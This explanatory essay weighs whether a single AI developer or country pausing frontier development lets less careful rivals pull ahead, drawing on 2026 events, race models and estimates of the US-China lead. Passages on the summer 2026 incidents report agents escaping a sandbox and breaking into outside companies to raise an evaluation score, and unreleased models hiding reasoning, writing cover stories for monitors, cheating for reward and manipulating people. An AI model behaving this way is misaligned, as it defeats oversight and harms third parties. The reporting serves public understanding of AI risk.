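# Unilateral AI pauses and less careful rivals: reciprocal limits, evidence thresholds and the costs of delay

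## What is a unilateral AI pause, and who wants one?

A unilateral AI pause is a halt to some part of AI development by one company or country while its rivals carry on. The standard objection is that if a careful developer stops, a less careful one will catch up and reach dangerous capabilities first. Many people raise this objection against a different kind of proposal, in which all the leading developers stop together, and in much of the public debate the two sides have been arguing about different proposals.

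The argument concerns frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. Training and running them takes compute, or processing power, which is what outsiders can count most easily because it sits in large stocks of specialised chips. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then speeds up the next round. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) that this causes alarm because people can no longer impose their will on the models they design and train once those models are more capable than they are. Part of this process has already begun. The American developer Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that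 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### The four choices behind any pause

Anyone who proposes a pause has to specify whom it binds, what stops, for how long, and what ends it. The word "unilateral" describes only whom the pause binds, and the other three choices affect its downsides just as much.

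The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human existence. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and expressly exempted other AI development. The pause was to bind "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The Decoder reported that Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had signed the letter. It has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but the laboratories carried on training. The letter called on them to spend the time writing shared safety protocols with outside experts, but named no finding that would end the pause. It also called for the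 pause to be verifiable but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out within days, did not explain how anyone would verify it.

It is hard to define exactly what a pause would stop. The activist group PauseAI (2024) would forbid training any general model that has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or that its developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4. An inspector could check the number of parameters and operations before a run begins, but the expected capability is a forecast. In 2023 a limit at GPT-4 would have blocked the next step up, but frontier models are now far more capable than GPT-4, so the same limit would stop frontier training altogether. People could still use existing chatbots, because the limit would apply to training new models and not to running finished ones. A wider pause would stop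 all capability research, including the search for algorithms that get more out of the same compute. PauseAI suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of such algorithms, arguing that one good idea can produce a sudden jump in capability.

A pause can end on a date or on a finding. The Statement on Superintelligence, a second appeal that the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, has been signed by more than 130,000 people. It sets no end date and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* quotes the text, "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". PauseAI goes further and accepts that the pause might never end, because alignment might turn out to be unsolvable. A developer that stops alone until scientists agree could be left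 permanently behind its rivals, whereas a two-week pause would set it back by roughly two weeks.

### The summer of 2026

For three years, calls for a pause came mostly from outside the leading companies. That changed after 21 July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident that happened while it was testing its own models, before any question of selling them arose. Its agents, AI systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios reports that the agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, and that they were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents'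 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board.

Supporters and opponents had mostly discussed pauses in the abstract, but OpenAI then carried out a small one by itself. It stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for passing tests) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold while it tried smaller ones first, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason besides the break-in, which was early evidence that Astra, a model then in preparation, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules.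 Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems, stopped training its new models too. Both companies largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

Sources describe these events differently. OpenAI used "pacing" in its title, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called it a pause in some aspects of training, and the Center for American Progress holds that neither company instituted any formal pause. Still, OpenAI's halt is easy to classify by the four choices. One company stopped certain training runs, most of them for two weeks, and restarting depended on safeguards and tests. That makes it a unilateral pause and also a conditional one, meaning that stated facts decide when it starts or ends.

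Pacing in the strict sense means running frontier research below its maximum speed without stopping it. The term spread with "Pacing the Frontier", a staff letter of 28 July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The letter opened with 1,224 signatures from employees of the leading laboratories and later passed 1,300. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. About 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a rough count that Mowshowitz also prints, which takes staff numbers from LinkedIn. These are small minorities, though organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff.

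The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that pacing would need. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they explained that no company would do so alone because every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal statement that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally and that survival therefore depended on coordination. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about a bridge the way AI experts disagree about the chance of catastrophe, the authorities would close the bridge at once.

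Martin attributes the preference for pacing AI development over pausing it, even if the danger is serious, to a certain fatalism in the industry. People there believe that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will, so an indefinite pause cannot hold. Slowing development might still give the people working on safeguards time to get them right. The argument is weaker against a pause with a fixed end, such as six months or until a given test, because such a pause does not need to hold forever.

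### The September calls and the political replies

In early September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. On the weekend of 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace frontier development. His plan ranged from outside inspectors to a negotiated speed limit. Within a day, Martin writes, leaders at OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI had agreed. Rivals of this size had never before jointly said that their own field was moving too fast, but none offered to stop first. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) notes that the companies could in theory slow their models at any time, but that their proposals depend on mutual action and, to an extent, on government. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them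 another reason not to fall behind, although OpenAI postponed its sale while it worked on safety.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already rejected a pause at a public event on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On 13 September Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, urged colleagues to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he argued that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). The Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer, however, had backed the staff letter in August (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition*, 2026) and wanted mandatory rules.

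Johnson also told reporters that companies could regulate themselves, and said, "If they want to slow it down, they should." He thus ruled out a legally required pause but invited companies to pause voluntarily, which they say competition prevents them from doing. This fits awkwardly with the rest of his position, because a voluntary pause by all the leading American laboratories would affect the country's lead over China in much the same way as the moratorium he rejected.

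Bessent's argument counts only against an American pause that China does not join. The Center for American Progress noticed this too, and suggested that Chinese cooperation might change the administration's calculation. Bessent was open to discussing shared risks with Beijing about a week later, according to *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The two governments have since agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other.

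### Keeping a finished model inside the company

A developer can also finish a model and decline to release it. This limits public access, but capability research continues and the company can use the model to help build the next one.

By November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about such a pause. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain. Training by reward had made them better at cheating for a higher score, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the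 companies to stop training new models altogether. A middle option was to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

Anthropic's spokesperson rejected the middle option as a solution: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The July break-in at Hugging Face supports this, because the agents responsible were running on unreleased models. Withholding release does protect the public from misuse by customers, and the company loses sales but keeps its technical lead. That makes it easier to do alone than a halt in training, but less useful against the danger the insiders described. Anthropic also pointed to delays in the early training of a recent model, made so that security work could catch up, which comes closer to a pause. It is hard to judge how many employees share the insiders' fears. Two dozen anonymous sources is a lot for a news story, but a small fraction of the roughly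 16,000 people who work at the two companies, by LinkedIn's count.

### Who asks for one side to stop

Scott Alexander's comic dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published in Astral Codex Ten, is about the confusion between the two kinds of pause. A supporter proposes that the United States negotiate a mutually enforceable pause with China, and an opponent replies that America cannot pause unilaterally. The supporter asks in turn whether the worry is that China would refuse, that it would sign and cheat, or that the world would lose the benefits of AI. Each time, the opponent answers that stopping alone would be foolish. The opponent is a caricature, but Bessent's remark resembles these replies.

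Alexander's supporter claims that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause and cites three sources. PauseAI says its main demand is an international pause under a treaty that China signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, wants enough major powers to say they are willing to halt that no country would fall behind by agreeing. David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests, describes a sequence in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China, and then everybody else. The 2023 letter also called for all key actors to stop, and the staff and executives asked for coordination in 2026.

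The claim is nearly right, but PauseAI's own proposal is a partial exception. In the October 2024 version, the group writes that individual countries "can and should" implement a pause right now, and names the United States and California in particular. It also grants that nobody can expect a country or company to hold back for long if others do not, so it is asking for a unilateral pause only as a short first step towards a treaty. Before the July incident, Mowshowitz thought it was premature to force a general slowdown, but he favoured making any laboratory stop frontier training if it could not pass safety requirements. If such a rule became American law, it would bind American companies whatever China did. Mills does not say whether the insiders in her report who want training to stop would wait for competitors to stop too.

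Opponents have a better reason to conflate the two proposals than the one Alexander attributes to them. Campaigners in Washington can press only the US government, and if a treaty then fails, their pressure might leave the United States restraining itself alone. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) found no sign in July that Beijing wanted to slow down. But this argument rests on a prediction about how a negotiation would go, and anyone who relies on that prediction has to defend it. The argument also doesn't weaken the case for a halt like OpenAI's, which lasted two weeks and did not wait for a treaty.

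## Could stopping alone put less careful developers in front?

Bessent's objection to an American pause predates the events of 2026. About a week after the 2023 open letter, Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole argued in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* that a unilateral halt might erode the advantages democracies hold over authoritarian competitors like China. They cited the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons during the Cold War and raced ahead to develop them. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) reports that Amodei set a limit on this argument in September 2026, holding that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead.

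Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Rivals will not stop when the careful developer does.
2. They can catch up before the pause ends.
3. They are less careful, so they are more likely to cause a catastrophe if they reach a dangerous capability first.
4. Whoever gets there first largely sets the risk for everyone.
5. The safety work done during the pause does not make up for the lost position.

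All five have to be true for the conclusion to follow. If any one is false, this objection fails, though a pause might still be a bad idea for other reasons, such as the harm caused by delay.

### Where the premises are weak

Rivals might slow down once the leader does, because they no longer have to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equally matched laboratories competing for a commercial prize. Each puts half of its compute into capability research, and together they face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one cuts that research to almost nothing, the other two reduce their share only from 50% to 35%, which is far from stopping. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. With a smaller prize, a slight cut by one laboratory would make the others speed up.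 These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. In this scenario, the total risk falls when one laboratory holds back alone because all three are equally dangerous, so the lead does not pass to a more dangerous one.

The first premise is also doubtful because China may not be pursuing the same goals as the United States. The podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026) contrasts an American focus on general intelligence and superintelligence with a Chinese focus on practical applications, efficiency and wide deployment. If that is right, Chinese developers have less reason to rush to take the lead during an American pause. But a country's aims can change once the leader has stopped and others have a chance to overtake it, and developers who want useful products still need capable models.

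The premise that rivals would catch up during a pause can be checked by measurement, and it is false for a short enough pause. A two-week pause could not have erased a lead of several months for OpenAI. Defenders of the argument can answer that short pauses add up, and that a narrower lead can do harm later even if no rival ever takes the lead.

The premise people most often take for granted is that rivals are less careful. Bauschard, a debate teacher who broadly agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop, still finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". The evidence for the premise is mixed, with some support coming mainly from the longer American tradition of research on frontier safety.

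The argument depends on the fourth premise more than it seems to. A second paper by Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), models two countries, with the follower six months behind and learning about safety at half the leader's rate. The main version assumes that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them completes the transition to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, for instance because the winner intervenes to protect everyone. Under that assumption, if both countries pause for two years, the chance of catastrophe is 7%. If the follower instead goes on to complete the transition too, adding its own danger, the chance is 79%. Gan acknowledges that the protective intervention is an assumption, not a result. Without it, being first protects nobody from the follower's mistakes, and losing first place matters much less. The usual reply, from 2023, is that good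 actors with AI will be needed to block bad ones. That may be true, but anyone who relies on it should be able to explain what the leader would do to the follower and whether the follower would accept it.

In Gan's two-country model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both pause. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from the leader's own pause, contrary to the fifth premise.

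This result depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. The value of safety research comes from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that outside safety assessments with a government cap on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that cut as the effect of a 12-month halt. A year of safety research might well reduce the risk by less, because researchers in a pause can test their methods only on existing models, and methods that work on those may fail on stronger ones. The leader also has to restart on time, because the follower in this model catches up after exactly 12 months.

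### The total risk of a pause

A short formula shows how the premises fit together. Let d be the length of the pause and q(d) the chance that the pausing side is still first when dangerous capabilities arrive. Let c(d) be the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it is first, and r the same chance for its rival. The total risk is then

R(d) = q(d)·c(d) + (1 − q(d))·r

A longer pause lowers c because it allows more time for safety work, but it also lowers q because the rival gains ground. The numbers in this table are invented and only illustrate this tradeoff.

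| Length of pause | q | c | Total risk if r = 0.40 | Total risk if r = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.220 | 0.202 |
| Six months | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.204 | 0.150 |
| Twelve months | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.280 | 0.172 |

For a six-month pause and the more dangerous rival, the sum is 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.204, which is slightly better than not pausing, even though the rival is twice as dangerous as the unpaused leader. A twelve-month pause is clearly worse than not pausing. With the less dangerous rival, both pauses help, and six months is still better than twelve.

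The rival is riskier than the careful developer in both columns, so whether a pause helps depends on how much riskier the rival is. Rearranging the formula shows that a pause of length d lowers the total risk only if r, the rival's risk, is below [q(0)·c(0) − q(d)·c(d)] / [q(0) − q(d)]. With the invented numbers, this break-even point is 0.48 for a six-month pause and 0.28 for a twelve-month pause. Two people who agree on everything else can therefore disagree about a one-year pause if one puts the rival's risk at 0.40 and the other at 0.22.

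The same reasoning shows when to end a pause. Another month is worthwhile as long as the fall in c, multiplied by the chance of still being first, exceeds the fall in q multiplied by the difference between r and c. In the example, the second six months lower c by only 0.02 but lower q by 0.3, so extending the pause would be worthwhile only if r were below about 0.15. The result is also sensitive to q. With r at 0.40, the six-month pause becomes harmful if the chance of staying first is below about 0.64, rather than the assumed 0.7.

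Two simplifications in the formula favour opponents of a pause. First, it counts only the danger from whichever developer is first. If both developers eventually reach the dangerous capability and either can cause a catastrophe independently, the total risk is 1 − (1 − c)(1 − r), and q drops out. With r at 0.40, the three totals become 0.52, 0.47 and 0.46, so each extension of the pause helps, if only a little. Second, the formula treats r as fixed, whereas economists who model technology races usually treat carelessness as a result of the race.

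### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this kind. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Precautions therefore make a team less likely to win. Skimping on safety gains little when μ is large, because capability decides the race, but a weak team can win by taking risks when μ is small.

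A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who builds the AI as long as it works, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. When no team knows any capability, including its own, all teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, since the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by e. But the team also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain, s·e·ε/μ, equals this loss when s = μ/(e·n). The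 chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(e·n), or zero if μ is at least e·n.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
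| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose from cutting corners. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of laboratories, from 53% for two to 75% for three and 81% for four. Lower enmity always reduces the danger, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend trust-building, joint projects and mergers between teams.

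The result on information surprised even its authors. The danger is lowest when nobody knows how capable anybody is. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader who learns that the runner-up is close has a reason to match its corner-cutting. (Between the two cases with some information the order can flip, and when skill counts for little and enmity is low, full information is safer than private information.)

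The model does not represent time, so no team in it can pause. The closest equivalent is for a team to take more precautions than the equilibrium calls for, which lowers its chance of winning. This is the simplest form of the objection to stopping alone. But all the teams have the same values, and none is reckless by nature. When each team knows its own capability, the weaker ones choose less safety only because they are weaker. This weakens the assumption that a less careful rival would remain less careful if it took the lead.

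### When a leader's slowdown is matched and when it is exploited

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can react to each other. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from zero to full speed. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises on its own at a steady speed g. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below this threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and its likelihood rises or stays the same as that firm moves further above the threshold. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with the other's at a rate β.

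Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of an all-out race in one number, the effective hazard, and find two cutoffs. When the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent restraint is not, because either firm would do better by abandoning restraint. Between that value and (1 − g)α, both are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. Above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by keeping to the safety threshold for a while, even against a rival that never slows down. The risk it avoids outweighs the competitive position it loses.

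One of the paper's worked examples comes very close to a unilateral pause. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead slows to the safe speed while its rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both continue safely and are better off than in a race. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start. The leader's first move is the same in both cases. Being wrong about the rival loses it only about 1.5%, but in a model of pure self-interest that is enough to stop it from slowing down.

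They find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, the reverse of the 2013 finding in *Racing to the Precipice*. If firms can hide new models internally for a while before releasing them, a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before the other notices. The teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot respond to what they learn, so knowing more about each other can only make them less careful. In the later model, firms hold back because the other could respond, and secrecy delays that response. The later model seems closer to how AI companies behave, since they watch each other's releases and adjust.

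In the model, both firms are equally careful. The danger depends only on how far the leading firm is above a threshold they share, so a leader that lets its rival overtake it loses only money. The model can therefore show when slowing down would benefit a self-interested company, but not what happens if a less careful company takes the lead.

There is a little experimental evidence on whether people's position in a race affects how careful they are. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up 338 people for a race of at least five rounds. In each round, players chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also paid more, but it added to the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players chose it more often when they had fallen behind or their opponent had just chosen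 it, and less often when they were ahead.

If developers behave like this, a rival that moves into the lead might become more careful, and a company that paused and fell behind might come back less careful. These effects would change the R(d) calculation in opposite directions. I would not rely on this much, because Fernández Domingos and Han tested these patterns only after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses, and the unsafe players endangered only themselves.

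### The argument from slack

Opponents of an early pause can argue that it uses up the lead that would let a developer be careful later, even if no rival overtakes that developer. The 2013 race model expresses this idea as a formula. When every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and the level of safety it chooses equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of disaster. Shrinking the lead to 0.25 raises that chance to 75%, although the same team still wins.

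Carl Shulman, one of the model's three authors, has since applied the same reasoning to countries. He argues that the closer the international race is as very powerful AI approaches, the less room there is for alignment work. A government could stop its own companies from building AI that might overthrow it, but it would need to be far more convinced of the danger if a foreign rival were close behind. On this view, an early American slowdown without an agreement is harmful because it shrinks the American lead before the time when a pause would help most. Shulman supports international agreements but objects to giving up that lead before one is in place.

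Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that companies can reduce risk by spending more on monitoring during training or by delaying whenever a risky situation comes up. Both are expensive, so a company needs some market power and a lead over at least the trailing companies to afford them. If the leaders paused now, Decker argues, the others would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. Decker was writing against what Scott Alexander calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that AI companies should stop at once whether or not anyone joins them. Alexander also thought this view needed arguing against, which suggests that a unilateral pause has more supporters than his dialogue acknowledged. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored Decker's post, though Decker says the views are independent of it.

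The argument depends on the danger being greater later than now. Decker is confident that it is, and sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. He compares the present with 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, over fears of misuse that look exaggerated in hindsight. The reports from Anthropic and OpenAI staff about models that were difficult to contain make fears in 2026 harder to dismiss. Gan also models the danger as coming late, with three quarters of it in the last three months of an 18-month transition. Even then, the leader has reason to use some of its lead early, because safety knowledge gained early protects every later model as well. When Gan simulated domestic rules that slowed the leader mainly towards the end while the follower kept racing, some of the rules raised the global risk, because the follower could catch up when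 both were already highly capable. The timing of a pause matters at least as much as its length, and neither pausing now nor pausing as late as possible is obviously right.

A further problem is that a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it for that purpose. In the 2013 model, the leader automatically uses its whole lead for safety. A real company can use its lead to earn more or to get further ahead. OpenAI's halt in the summer shows that a leader will sometimes give up two weeks of its lead after a serious incident, but that falls far short of a policy. In Gan's model of laboratories, extra safety work even makes the race faster. If each laboratory has to devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, all of them raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%. Under a common limit on research, the same safety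 effort reduces it to 4%.

It also matters whether the lead belongs to a country or a company. The United States may be well ahead of China while no American company is far enough ahead of the others to have time to spare. The country can then use its lead to be more careful only if the companies slow down together or the government makes them. China may also see the lead as a threat. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy, that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

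### Which developers are less careful?

Amodei fears a Chinese lead because he thinks Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". He is making a claim about each country, and the evidence does not fully support either.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, gives a mixed picture of AI safety in China. Technical research on frontier safety has deep roots in the United States but is newer in China. It includes testing whether a model can find new pathogens or deliberately evade a human operator's control, the dangers people usually mean by catastrophe. This difference supports Amodei. But over the past four years China has introduced the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, with mandatory registration and testing of models. Its early rules served mainly to control information online. More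 recent ones cover the labelling of AI-generated content, companion chatbots and, increasingly, AI agents.

Chinese regulators test models for politically sensitive answers, but a dangerous model can pass such a test, so the regulation is weak evidence of care about loss of control. Still, the regulators already have procedures for inspecting models, which they could use for other risks. American developers were still working under largely voluntary arrangements when House Speaker Johnson told them to slow down by themselves if they wanted to. A government that can already require tests may find it easier to stop a reckless project than one that has to pass a law first.

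The events of 2026 are hard to reconcile with Amodei's description of careful American companies. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an article marking a year since the book of the same name, traces OpenAI's trouble to May, when agents first broke loose inside the company. The public heard about it roughly two months later. The full extent came out only in August and was much worse than the first announcements had implied. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. Yudkowsky and colleagues want a halt to all such work and have every reason to choose the worst examples, but the companies and outside investigators have confirmed the main incidents.

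The less careful rival need not be foreign, either. Decker fears that companies which care about safety would lose their lead over the rest, and does not distinguish between American and foreign companies. Racing tends to promote secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, so it may also make careless developers harder to identify. The same article cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The count is old, and most of those programmes were probably never close to the frontier, but "the rival" in the formula still stands for a whole group of developers.

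Who belongs to that group depends on who pauses. If one American company stops alone, the beneficiary may well be another American company, possibly a less careful one. A pause under American law would stop all American companies, and r would then refer to developers abroad. Sheehan describes China's rules and research traditions but does not measure how safely Chinese models behave, so r cannot be estimated from his account. He expects leaders in each country to assume that the other is sacrificing safety to win as long as they know nothing about its tests and safeguards.

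## How big is the lead, and how fast would a pause use it up?

Whether a rival would catch up with a paused leader depends on how big the lead is and how fast it shrinks. In 2026, estimates have put the American lead over China at two months, eight months, 3%, 6%, seven to one and nine to one. Several of these figures can be true together, because they measure different things. A lead in capability is the time a rival would need to match the leader's present models. A lead in research speed is the extra progress the leader makes each month, and a lead in compute is the ratio of the leader's stock of chips to the rival's. A halt in research brings the leader's research speed to zero and shrinks its capability lead from the first day, but doesn't reduce its stock of chips.

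### How far ahead American models are

The most fully documented estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. It was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested up to then. CAISI used a method from exam research, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that model i solves task j is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted these abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, or standard test sets, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the scale it used to report ability, each additional 200 points triples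 a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

By DeepSeek's own results, its model matched American models only about two months old. The six-month disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition, but on PortBench, a private test of translating programs from one language to another, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%. CAISI is an American agency and may prefer to find an American lead, but it fixed its list of tests in advance. Two of the tests were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train for them.

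Percentage gaps look small for a similar reason. When two models both score above 90% on a test, little room is left for a gap, however long the weaker one took to reach that score. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. Nobody can work out from such percentages how many months a pause could safely last.

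Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every frontier model on it since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Many Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download them. Epoch AI found that open-weight models in general have trailed closed ones by an average of only four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. But Epoch AI's long-run trend is about 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. Either the frontier has moved unusually fast in 2026 or the estimated lag depends on how one converts points into months.

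That conversion can introduce error. Laboratories release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, describes three ways to measure the lag: counting from the American model just below, counting from the one just above, or fitting smooth lines and comparing those, which scaling01 prefers. If a Chinese model comes out in June with a score halfway between those of American models from October and January, it is eight months behind by the first method, five by the second and about six and a half by the third. For a government planning a six-month pause, the choice of method could determine whether any lead appears to remain at the end.

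The latest estimates are at the longer end. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang puts the lead at six to nine months. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as Washington and the American laboratories cut off China's access to chips and model outputs.

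These comparisons mostly cover released models. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI describe much stronger unreleased ones, so the true American lead may be longer, though Chinese developers may be holding models back too. The lead may also be longer in the abilities that matter most here, such as hacking. When British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on hacking tasks in July, it performed significantly below the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The same model helped persuade Bloomberg's analysts that China was catching up.

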